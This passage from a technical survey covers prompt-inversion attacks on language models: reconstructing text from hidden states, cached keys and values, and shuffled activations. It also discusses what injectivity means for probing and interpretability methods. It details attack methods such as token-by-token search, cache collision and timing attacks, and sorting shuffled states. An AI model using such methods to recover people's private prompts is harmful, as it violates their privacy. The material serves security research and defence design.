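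On Llama 2 prompts of at most 63 tokens, the first version recovered 52.6% exactly from layer 2 but only 6.1% from layer 8, where the gradients grew to around 10^12. In a second version, they wrote each vector as a weighted sum of fixed orthogonal basis vectors and adjusted the coefficients within limits, which kept the gradients small. This version recovered 48.2% of prompts exactly from layer 8, 31.7% from layer 16 and 27.4% from layer 24, but only 4.0% from layer 32, the last layer.

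They then used the second version on Llama 3 8B, with states from layer 16 of 32. They tested the 25 longest prompts from each of four collections, two medical and two coding. With the best settings, token F1 was about 97 to 98 on the medical collections and 92 to 95 on the coding ones. Their longest example, a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, had an F1 of 87. The method recovered none of the long Llama 3 prompts exactly. On Qwen2.5-Coder, it exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts from one coding collection and 50% from the other.

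Recovery was imperfect mostly because of limits in the method. Many errors came from the last step, which chooses the token nearest to the recovered vector. In one prompt, "friend" became "boyfriend" because the correct token was the third nearest. An attacker with the weights can check each token against the observed state, so testing the nearest few candidates from left to right would probably fix many such errors.

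### Without the weights

Dong and colleagues also considered an attacker who can see the hidden states but not the weights. If someone fine-tuned the target from a public model, the attacker can often identify that model, because fine-tuning changes the states only slightly. But even these slight changes broke the gradient method. With a public Llama 3 model adjusted to imitate models fine-tuned from it, the best average F1 was 43.

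Dong and colleagues did better with a trained inverter. They assume that the attacker can obtain the target model's hidden states for the attacker's own texts, and train a T5-base model on the pairs of hidden states and text. On layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the inverter exactly recovered 61.4% of instructions averaging 26 tokens, 13.0% of prompts averaging 89 tokens, and none of those averaging 177 tokens, though its token F1 on the longest set was still 73.

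For longer prompts, they trained the inverter on about 9,500 general instructions. It worked well on medical questions but produced no meaningful text for coding prompts, which were very different from its training data. Its mistakes were also harder to spot than those of the gradient method, which leaves stray foreign words where it fails, because the inverter writes fluent text that may omit whole sentences from the middle or end of the prompt.

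The table compares these methods with SIPIT and vec2text from the earlier sections. The access column includes what an attacker needs to make training data.

| What the attacker holds | Method | Access needed | Exact or approximate | Longest text tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at every position | SIPIT | weights | exact | 200 tokens |
| Hidden states at every position | *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, gradient method | weights | approximate, sometimes exact | 4,112 tokens |
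| Hidden states at every position | *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, trained inverter | states for the attacker's own texts | approximate, often exact if short | about 1,000 tokens |
| One last-token state | Badger | running the model | approximate, poor beyond 16 tokens | 512 tokens |
| One last-token state | Alhalawani and colleagues | running the model | meaning only | one sentence |
| One sentence embedding | vec2text | queries to the encoder | often exact at 32 tokens, then approximate | 128 tokens |
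| Probabilities for one step | *Language Model Inversion* | probabilities for the attacker's own prompts | approximate, about a quarter exact | 64 tokens |
| Probabilities for several steps | Nazir and colleagues | probabilities for the attacker's own prompts | approximate, up to 60% exact | short instructions |
| One text response | Suhail and colleagues | queries to the model, and its tokeniser | approximate, sometimes exact | about 30 tokens |

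## What recoverability does and does not tell interpretability researchers

Inverters often fail on long texts, and probes often do worse on deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues write that such failures don't mean the information is missing. They also claim that injectivity gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". The first claim is correct in exact arithmetic, but it weakens the second.

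### The same information at every layer

The entropy of a prompt S, written H(S), is the uncertainty about which prompt it is, measured in bits. With four equally likely prompts, it is 2 bits. The mutual information between the prompt and a hidden state R is the part of this uncertainty that the state removes:

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R)

Here H(S | R) is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains once the state is known. If every prompt has its own last-token state, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information equals the prompt's entropy. The theorem covers every layer, so the mutual information is the same after each one. The mutual information between the state and any property of the prompt is also constant across layers. If two of the four prompts are in French, whether a prompt is in French is 1 bit of information, and the last-token state contains that bit at every layer.

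Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument about BERT five years before the theorem. They assumed that BERT never produces the same hidden state for two different sentences or positions, because the space of hidden states has room for them all. Neither that reasoning nor the theorem proves this for BERT. If the assumption holds, BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that in a certain sense probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all".

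When researchers report that information fades with depth, either it must have become harder to extract or rounding must have destroyed it. Rounding probably explains little of the fading, since searches through ordinary prompts found no two with the same hidden state at 8-bit precision or higher.

The theorem also holds for a model with randomly initialized parameters. An untrained decoder's hidden states have the same mutual information with a review's sentiment as a trained decoder's hidden states or the review's text do. Mutual information therefore does not help researchers determine what a model has learned.

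Researchers can only estimate the mutual information between hidden states and a linguistic property, and they use probes to do it. A probe's average loss gives an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains about the property, and so a lower limit on the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest limit. They compared BERT's hidden states with vectors that depend only on the word itself, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of them. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's estimate was higher in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. They assume that a hidden state identifies its sentence, and therefore the word, so the true difference can't be negative. Under that assumption, an estimate that shows no gain reflects the limits of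 the probe and the data, or a gain too small to measure.

### Information that a given reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a quantity that can decrease from one layer to the next. The paper starts with the example of an encrypted message. The message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is close to useless to anyone with a real computer.

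Their definition fixes a set V of prediction methods that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Each method f takes an observation x and gives a probability to every possible value y of the property Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average error that any method in the set can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

(Strictly, it is the limit that the methods can approach.) The usable information is the reduction in error that comes from seeing X:

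I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest error without seeing X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the property is whether they are equal. The state determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and turns it into a probability. Each number is 1 equally often whether or not the two match, so the best linear probe always outputs 50%, and the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer adds a third number, the product of the first two, a linear probe can read the answer from its sign. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

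Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues think usable information better describes what neural networks do, since the layers turn raw input into a form that simple predictors can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction when comparing networks, because a property stored in a highly non-linear form can be fully present but hardly usable.

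This accounts for the probing results in the earlier sections. When a linear probe recovers the current token less often at layer 20 than at layer 5, the linearly usable information about the token has fallen. This is a finding about the model, which the injectivity theorem neither contradicts nor explains. The finding holds only for the chosen set of methods, and the estimate also depends on the amount of data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from N examples. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for richer sets of methods, so a flexible probe trained on little data can give a misleading estimate of what is usable.

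For interpretability, the most relevant set of functions would be those that the model's own later layers can compute. Linear probes are a rough substitute, because attention and feed-forward blocks can also combine the entries of a hidden state non-linearly.

### Distinct states do not make a probe work

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into 256 bits. Collisions must exist, since there are more texts than outputs, but nobody has found one, so in practice the function separates texts as reliably as a language model does. Yet the hashes of "The cat sat down" and "The cat sat up" have no discernible relationship. A probe trained to detect sentences about animals from the hashes of a thousand sentences, half of them about animals, would do no better than chance on a new sentence, even though the hash determines the sentence and therefore its topic.

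A probe trained on some texts works on others because language models give related texts related hidden states. That structure comes from the models' architecture and training, not from injectivity.

Injectivity also makes a probe's success less meaningful. If every prompt in a finite set has its own state, then for any labelling of the prompts, even a random one, some function maps each state to its prompt's label. A sufficiently flexible probe can find such a function for its training prompts. Researchers therefore run controls with random labels, as Li and Subramani did.

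Pimentel and colleagues reject the common worry that a complex probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. They argue that there is no difference between the two in information-theoretic terms. This is right if the question is what the state determines, but injectivity already answers that question for every property of the prompt. For anyone who wants to know how the network represents a property, it matters a great deal how much of the computation the probe performs.

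A probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Researchers test whether it does by changing the hidden state and observing the output.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Causal abstraction is a widely used framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing the stored value has the effect the algorithm predicts.

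Sutter and colleagues studied the task of deciding whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). For the input A, A, B, C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "false". One algorithm for this task first computes a variable for each pair and then compares the two variables. To test whether a network stores the variable for the left pair at some layer, one can proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as A, A, B, C, and on a source input, such as D, E, F, F.
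2. Apply an alignment map to both hidden states. This is an invertible function that turns a hidden state into a list of the same length, in which certain entries are supposed to hold the variable.
3. Replace those entries in the base list with the ones from the source list.
4. Apply the inverse of the map and let the network finish its computation from the changed hidden state.

The left pair doesn't match in the source input. If the network works like the algorithm, the swap sets the left variable to "no match" while the right one remains "no match", and the output changes to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

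Causal abstraction doesn't restrict the alignment map, although most researchers use linear ones. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as texts are, and every layer must be injective. Every layer must also have, for each possible output, a hidden state that leads to it. Finally, the network must have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

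Roughly, an unrestricted map can itself perform the algorithm's computation. The hidden state identifies the input, so the map can compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have and write it into the chosen entries. Each output has some hidden state that leads to it, so the inverse map can turn any mixture of swapped entries into a state that makes the network give the right answer. A perfect score is therefore no evidence of how the network computes.

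The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues strengthens the case against unrestricted causal analysis because it supports the assumption that trained decoders are injective.

### Experiments with more powerful maps

The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three types of map. The simplest leaves the hidden state unchanged, so each variable has to occupy particular neurons. The second is linear, and the third is a reversible neural network whose complexity they could vary.

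A small three-layer network trained on the equality task answered correctly more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps fell substantially at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the pair variables are easy to find in the early layers and disappear or change form later. With the non-linear map, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in all layers.

One algorithm, which copies the first item and compares it later, scored about 50% with every map, roughly chance level for a task with two answers. The experiment did not find the map that exists in theory, and further tests suggested that the hidden states do encode the first item but the reversible network was too small to use that information.

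They also ran the analysis on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. With the most complex map, accuracy for the algorithm with two pair variables was still above 80%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually became as accurate as the most complex one.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model must complete a sentence with the right name. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then returns the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

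Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for randomly initialised models, even though they cannot predict which name should follow. After training, the alignment was less accurate for the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had compressed their hidden states into fewer directions, making the information harder for the map to extract.

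The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even before then. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. Most likely, the maps learned to do the task themselves and used the network mainly as a source of distinguishable states. In another experiment, the maps failed on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training, which supports this explanation. A map that had found a real variable for the order of the names should work for any names.

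### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues call their result the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever algorithm they propose. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

Some researchers recommend choosing the type of map case by case. They suggest using linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Earlier researchers faced the same choice with probes. They proposed measuring the trade-off directly or comparing accuracy on real and random labels, but did not settle the question.

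In the name task, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own, which looks like a good argument for linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

Two of their tests are still useful as routine checks. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the accuracy the map can produce on its own. Testing on names or objects absent from training shows whether the map has learned a general rule. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of evidence, because it guarantees only that a perfect map exists for the given inputs, not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

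### Hidden states described in words

Activation verbalisation, a newer group of methods, uses a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary language. Patchscopes inserts a single hidden state into a model's run on a different prompt, such as a request to name a city, and lets the model continue. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about the hidden states at every position in a layer. The model under study is called the target, and the model that writes the description is called the verbaliser. They are often copies of the same model.

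Proponents present such descriptions as showing what the target model knows. But if the hidden states determine the prompt, a verbaliser can give correct answers by reconstructing the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this could explain the methods' success. They use "privileged information" to mean information that can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

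One test of methods that use a language model to describe hidden states in words reused questions from earlier evaluations, for example about the currency of the United States. Llama 3.1 8B served as both the target model and the verbaliser. As a baseline, the same model was given the original text and the question, without any hidden states.

They then trained inverters on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct text from the target's hidden states at layer 15. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to Llama, again without hidden states. The figures are the percentages of answers that contained the right word:

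| Question | Patchscopes, one hidden state | Text reconstructed from one state | LIT, states at all positions | Text reconstructed from all positions | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 31 | 44 | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country of a food | 21 | 25 | 45 | 59 | 58 |
| Company behind a product | 32 | 39 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Position of an athlete | 41 | 21 | 66 | 58 | 59 |
| Sport of an athlete | 73 | 49 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
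| Constellation of a star | 28 | 5 | 41 | 42 | 43 |

A model that saw only the text reconstructed from one hidden state did at least as well as Patchscopes on half of the questions. It did worse on questions about athletes and stars, perhaps because one state doesn't preserve an unusual name well enough. The comparison favours Patchscopes, which inserts the state at each layer of the model in turn and is scored as successful if any resulting answer is right. When Li and colleagues limited Patchscopes to one source layer and one insertion layer, its scores fell to 6–16%.

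Text reconstructed from the states at all positions gave almost the same scores as the original text. It matched or beat LIT on four of the six questions. LIT was significantly better on the two about athletes, even compared with the original text, so Li and colleagues' statement that neither method beats the baseline is true on average but not for every question.

They suggest that the baseline loses points because it gives long answers and only the first 20 tokens count. But a version of Llama fine-tuned on LIT's question-and-answer data and given reconstructed text scored only 52% and 39% on the athlete questions, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The hidden states may have contributed something on those questions.

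### Whose knowledge a description reflects

Matching scores show that a verbaliser could succeed without the target's knowledge, but not that it does. To test whether it uses that knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the target on their biographies, which gave each person a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. The verbaliser had never seen these biographies, so it could answer correctly only by reading the target's hidden states or by guessing.

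LIT named the right country 72% of the time when people's attributes fitted the stereotypes that go with their names, but only 3% of the time after Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people. After the shuffle, the verbaliser's answers agreed better with the original, stereotypical attributes than with the ones the target had learned, so it was apparently inferring the country from the name. With invented names and attributes, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although separate tests confirmed that the target had learned the facts.

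They then also fine-tuned the verbaliser on a larger set of invented people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. Averaged over the six attributes, Patchscopes now scored 35% and LIT 24%. As a control, they replaced the target with the ordinary Llama model, which had no information about these people, and the averages were 37% and 27%. Since the scores were no lower, most of the correct answers must have come from the verbaliser.

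The injectivity theorem helps to explain the difficulty. For fixed weights, the hidden state is a function of the prompt, so it contains no information beyond the prompt, in the sense of mutual information. The target's knowledge can, however, add usable information. If the target has learned that an invented person comes from Peru, its layers might turn the name into a state from which a simple reader can extract "Peru". A reader without the target's weights can't get that from the name alone. A claim to have read a model's knowledge is therefore a claim about ease of extraction, and the evidence must show that the reader did not supply the knowledge.

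Such evidence would come from the tests Li and colleagues propose, which use facts from after the verbaliser's training data ends or inputs to which the two models give different answers. If the verbaliser changes its answer when it receives the target's hidden states, it is probably using them. When an evaluation relies on common knowledge, a text-only baseline shows how much of the score can be achieved without hidden states.

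They tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on short factual questions, although they report the same trends on other tasks. As with any probe, a score of zero on the invented people shows only that these two verbalisers couldn't read the knowledge from the hidden states, not that it was absent.

### Inputs with nearly the same activation

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, use inversion to study what information an activation encodes, rather than to recover the one input behind it. They collect many inputs that produce nearly the same activation and compare them. The activation clearly encodes whatever these inputs share, while whatever varies among them has little effect on the activation.

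They define the set of inputs to inspect as a preimage with a tolerance:

B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

where z is the activation to interpret, f(x) is the activation that input x produces at the same place in the network, D is a distance and ε is the tolerance. In most of their experiments, D is the straight-line distance divided by the length of z, and ε is 0.1.

The method would be useless without the tolerance. If every prompt has its own activation, the exact preimage contains only the original prompt, which leaves no other inputs to compare it with. Huang and colleagues noted this before the theorem, reasoning that even a token with an attention weight of 0.0001 leaves some trace, so inputs with exactly the same activation would share all the text up to the activation's position.

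Suppose that a component outputs two numbers, the count of a letter in the input and the letter's place in the alphabet divided by 1,000. Three occurrences of "g" give (3, 0.007), three of "m" give (3, 0.013) and four of "g" give (4, 0.007). The exact output determines both the letter and the count. But if we accept any output within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from (3, 0.007), the preimage contains three occurrences of any letter and excludes four of "g", which shows that the component mainly passes on the count.

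Finding these inputs by trying every possible text would take too long, so the method uses a trained inverter:

1. Run the network on many inputs and save the activations.
2. Train a small language model to write an input when given its activation.
3. For the activation of interest, let this model generate many inputs, adding noise to the activation so that the results vary.
4. Run each generated input through the original network, measure the distance of its activation from z, and sort the inputs into those within the tolerance and those outside it.

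Because of the last step, a bad guess by the inverter does no harm. It would be more serious if the inverter never generated some type of input, since the activation would then look more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues checked for this by listing all inputs in one case study. They also wrote inputs that contradicted their interpretations, and all of these fell outside the tolerance.

### What two small networks pass on and ignore

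The simplest case Huang and colleagues study is a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. It receives a string of letters, then a target letter, and has to output how many times the target occurs in the string. It was right 99.5% of the time. They examined an input with three occurrences of "g".

After the attention step of the first layer, the generated inputs within the tolerance all had "g" as the target, but some contained it four times instead of three. After the feed-forward block, only inputs with three remained, so this block had made the count more distinct. In the second layer, the colon before the answer takes information from the target letter. The inputs within the tolerance there still had a count of three, but the target could be "c" or "m". The network had kept the count and mostly dropped the letter, which was no longer needed.

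They tested this explanation by replacing activations with those from an input that differed in one letter. Replacing either the first-layer attention output at the target letter or the second-layer output at the colon accounted for the whole change in the answer.

Huang and colleagues used the method to explain why a network that adds three-digit numbers sometimes gets the first digit of the sum wrong. To predict that digit, the network combines the hundreds digits with the carry from the tens. In a sum such as 345 + 255 = 600, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the ones. The network didn't reliably pass this information on, and Huang and colleagues found that this accounted for all its mistakes on the first digit. They also applied the method to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier researchers had linked to the indirect-object task. The results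 suggested a different role for only three of them.

The addition network also contains information that researchers can recover but the network doesn't use. Huang and colleagues looked at the hidden state of the plus sign after the first layer, for the sum 982 + 347. The inputs with the closest states all began with 98, which suggests that the state encodes the first two digits. However, the states of any two inputs at this position were at most 0.0184 apart, so with the usual tolerance of 0.1, the preimage contains every possible input. When they replaced the state with its average over all test inputs, the network's output probabilities hardly changed, with a KL divergence below one millionth for every digit of the answer.

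### The choice of tolerance

The method's conclusion depends on the tolerance ε that the researcher chooses. For the addition 920 + 878, with a small ε, one activation seems to encode the individual hundreds and tens digits. With a larger ε, it seems to encode the hundreds digits but only the sum of the tens digits, which is 9. With a still larger ε, it seems to encode only approximate sums, about 17 for the hundreds digits and about 9 for the tens digits.

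Huang and colleagues argue that conclusions drawn at different tolerances (ε) differ in detail but don't contradict one another. They are right, because each larger preimage contains the smaller ones, so raising ε can only remove details. But they chose ε so that the preimage showed coherent concepts, which means the researcher's expectations can influence the result.

A fixed distance can also miss differences that the next block uses. In the letter-counting network, the activations for three and four occurrences of "g" were within the tolerance before the feed-forward block, but the block separated them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their distance weights all directions equally, which may not suit every network. To establish that a component does not use some feature of the input, researchers still have to replace the activation and check the output, as Huang and colleagues did.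 They applied the method to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and they expect that applying it to larger models would first require better ways to narrow down which components to inspect.

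## Privacy of stored and transmitted activations

As *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out, the company that runs a hosted chatbot receives each prompt verbatim and may log it, so it has no need to reconstruct the text from hidden states. Reconstruction matters when someone has the hidden states but not the text. That could be an outsider who breaks into part of the system, a partner that runs some of the computation, or the host itself if the user has tried to hide the prompt from it.

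### Where activations leave the user's control

| Setting | What an outsider would hold | Access to the model | Recovery that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference split between a device and a server, or among several companies | hidden states at every position, from one layer | full if the model is open, otherwise only some layers | exact search with the weights, a trained inverter without them |
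| Cached keys and values | two vectors per position, usually for every layer | the host has the weights, and so does everyone if the model is open | exact search with the weights |
| Vector database | one embedding per passage | usually queries to the encoder | approximate, often exact for short passages |
| Logged activations | every position, or only the last-token state | varies | exact from every position with the weights, otherwise approximate |

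In split inference, a phone or laptop runs a model's first layers and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. Some frameworks similarly divide a large model among many participants. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a participant can record the states it receives and later reconstruct the prompt. It completes its share of the computation as usual, so its behaviour would not alert the others. To use the token-by-token search (SIPIT), the participant would also need the layers before its own, which it can download if the model is open.

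*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) tests three prompt inference attacks on Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5, GPT-2 and BERT. Two of the attacks reconstructed prompts with over 90% accuracy. The third, for an attacker with few queries and no extra data, exceeded 50% accuracy in most cases.

Companies can also split the fine-tuning of a model between parties that exchange activations. According to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), an attack called BiSR reconstructs private training texts from these activations. The attacker can start from the public version of the model because fine-tuning changes its weights only a little. BiSR's developers report that it still worked against three representative defences.

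Vector databases store sentence embeddings for search. Some service providers collect only embeddings from users, never the text, and Seputis and colleagues note that many people have considered this better for privacy. But attackers can invert these embeddings without the encoder's weights, and the attacks work on current commercial encoders.

Some systems also store activations. Słowikowski and Majewski mention retrieval systems that compute the hidden states of sensitive documents in advance and keep them for later use. If the stored file has a hidden state for every token position and the model is open, the file is close to a copy of the text. A file of only last-token states reveals much less with the methods known so far.

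### Cached keys and values

A decoder needs information about all earlier positions to produce each new token. Every layer multiplies the vector at each position by two matrices to get a key, which helps set the attention weights, and a value, which is the content attention passes on. Servers store the keys and values in a key–value cache so that they don't have to recompute them for every new token.

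Luo, Shao and colleagues point out in *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) that providers usually encrypt the connection to the user but store the cache and move it between machines unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow down responses. Even services that process prompts in trusted hardware, which hides its memory from whoever operates the machine, deliberately keep the cache unencrypted outside the protected memory so that they can serve many users quickly. The operator can read it there without breaking in.

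Their attacker is the operator, who has the cache and the model's weights. The simplest attack is algebraic. If v is the value vector, x the vector that entered the attention step and W the value matrix, then

v = Wx, and so x = W⁻¹v

In the first layer, x corresponds to a token's embedding, so a lookup in the embedding table gives the token. The attack works on the original LLaMA-7B, whose W is square. Llama 3, Qwen and DeepSeek use shorter keys and values to save memory, so their W has no inverse. For example, if x has two entries and W only adds them, an output of 3 could come from (2, 1) or (1, 2).

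An attacker can still identify the token, because few vectors can occur in the first layer. If the vocabulary's embeddings are (2, 1), (0, 1) and (4, 0), only (2, 1) gives a value of 3. Luo and colleagues' collision attack extends this to any layer. It works like SIPIT but compares keys and values instead of hidden states.

To save time, the attack tries tokens in descending order of the probability the model assigns them. It tests them in batches and stops when a candidate's distance from the stored vectors is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. If the distances were normally distributed, about one wrong token in 740 would pass this test by chance. The test is therefore reliable only if the right token's distance is much further below the average, as the distances measured between hidden states suggest it is.

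In another attack, which needs no search, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction to repeat the previous content. The model's answer may be a paraphrase, so this attack is better at revealing what a prompt was about than its exact wording.

An outsider can sometimes use response times to learn about a cache without reading it. If two users' requests begin with the same text, a server can reuse the cached part, and the second user gets a faster answer. *CachePrune* (2026) describes an attacker who sends guesses, notes which ones get fast answers, and gradually reconstructs someone else's prompt. Luo and colleagues consider this impractical, since common server software stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^80 possible blocks.

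That count applies only if the attacker knows nothing about the text. If a user has filled in one word of a standard form, the attacker may know the other 15 tokens in the block, which leaves at most 100,000 guesses. A server can prevent the attack by never sharing caches between users, but according to *CachePrune* this loses much of the speed gained from caching.

A cache can leak text from positions it doesn't contain. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports an experiment in which a family name came before a passage. The researchers kept only the cache for the passage and reused it to answer a question about the passage. The name leaked in 35 of 100 cases, because attention had already copied information about it into the passage's keys and values. Deleting the positions that contain a name therefore doesn't reliably delete the name. *KV-Repurpose* avoids the problem by computing reusable caches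 from the passage alone.

### Shuffled hidden states

Users who want to hide a prompt from the host can use secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing by itself. For example, one computer might hold 12 and another −5 as shares of the number 7. Each computer can add and scale its shares on its own, but functions such as softmax require the computers to communicate a great deal. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) report a slowdown of thousands of times in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*.

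Three proposed schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, save time by showing one party the actual hidden states in shuffled order. In STIP, the user shuffles the entries of each token's embedding, and the server runs a copy of the model whose weights are shuffled to match. For example, a layer that computes 2a + 3b by applying the weights (2, 3) to the input (a, b) gets the same result by applying (3, 2) to (b, a). The designers argued that the server could never find the right order, because a vector with 4,096 entries has about 10^13,000 possible orders.

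Thomas and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify tokens from shuffled hidden states without finding the original order of the entries. Suppose the server sees the shuffled state (0.3, −1.2, 0.8). The attacker runs the candidate tokens through the model and sorts the entries of each resulting state. If "cat" gives (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and "dog" gives (0.7, 0.4, −1.0), the sorted states are (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8) and (−1.0, 0.4, 0.7). The observed state also sorts to (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8), so the attacker infers that the token is "cat".

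Shuffling the rows of hidden states doesn't protect the prompt either. In a decoder, only the first position's row depends on a single token, so the attacker computes the hidden state for each candidate token and looks for a match among all the rows. Only one of the remaining rows depends on that token and one more, so the attacker finds the second token the same way, and repeats this until they have recovered the prompt in its original order.

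The attack was tested on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, drawn from web text, using states from six layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From unshuffled states, it recovered every token in all of the prompts for Gemma and in 99.7 to 100% of them for Llama. When both the positions and the entries were shuffled, it fully recovered 99.0 to 99.9% of the prompts for Gemma and 97.6 to 98.9% for Llama. A small test on prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results for unshuffled states.

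Recovering 50 tokens took about two minutes. The attack uses a language model to put likely tokens first and tries about 100 per position on average. It stops at the first candidate within its tolerance, so it doesn't have to score the whole vocabulary, contrary to the description by Nikolaou and colleagues. Stopping early causes most of the rare errors. At an unexpected line break or an accidentally doubled word, the attack sometimes accepts a likely token before it reaches the right one, which would have matched more closely.

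STIP and Centaur also keep the embedding table secret from the server, which could use it to test candidates. But many models use the same table, transposed, to compute their output scores, and the server has a shuffled copy of that. For other models, Thomas and colleagues suggest that the server could build its own table from embeddings collected over repeated requests.

The designers of STIP and Centaur also made a theoretical argument based on distance correlation, which measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. On average, a randomly transformed and shuffled vector has a lower distance correlation with the original than a single random weighted sum of the original's entries has. They assumed that nobody could reconstruct a vector from one such sum. But the attacker only has to choose among the tokens in a vocabulary. If the sums for three candidates are 1.7, 0.4 and −2.1,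 one number is enough to tell them apart. Thomas and colleagues prove that these sums often preserve differences between vectors, but they haven't tried using them in the attack.

These attacks haven't broken a complete shuffle, in which any entry can move to any position in the matrix. Only some parts of a model can work on states shuffled that way, because softmax and layer normalisation depend on which entries belong together.

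A cache allows stronger shuffling, since its owner can undo it before using the contents. Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which multiplies the cache by secret invertible matrices and shuffles each block in a new random order. In tests, their own three attacks recovered only noise from the protected cache. The model's accuracy hardly changed, and responses took less than 1% longer in most cases, partly because some of the matrices can be built into the model's weights in advance. The matrices must be kept where an attacker can't read them, for example inside trusted hardware. An earlier scheme, KV-Shield, used one fixed order, which Luo and colleagues found vulnerable to statistical analysis.

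### How much noise is enough

Adding noise to a hidden state does not protect against the token-by-token search if the noise has norm less than Δ/2, where Δ is the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. The noisy state is then still closer to the correct candidate's state than to any other.

Random noise has to be much longer still, because most of it points in directions that don't lead towards another candidate. Suppose the defender adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each entry. The chance that a wrong candidate at distance Δ looks closer than the right one is

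Φ(−Δ / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In GPT-2 Small, the closest pair of continuations was 4.64 apart on average in the last layer. Noise with a total length of half that distance, 2.32, has a σ of about 0.08 per entry, because the state has 768 entries. The chance of confusing the pair is then practically zero. To confuse it 1% of the time, σ has to be about 1, and the total length of the noise is then about 28, or twelve times half the gap.

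The rest of the model uses the same noisy state. If two tokens' rows in the output matrix are 3 apart and σ is 1, the noise typically changes the difference between their scores by about 3. If the better token led by 1, the noise would reverse their order 37% of the time. As σ increases, the model may therefore become useless before the noise stops an attacker from recovering the text.

Thomas and colleagues added noise to the input embeddings of Gemma-2-2B-IT as a defence and scored the recovered text by Rouge-L. For each defence, they report the layer where the attack did best. They also report scores on LiveBench, which covers language, reasoning and mathematics, relative to the unmodified model.

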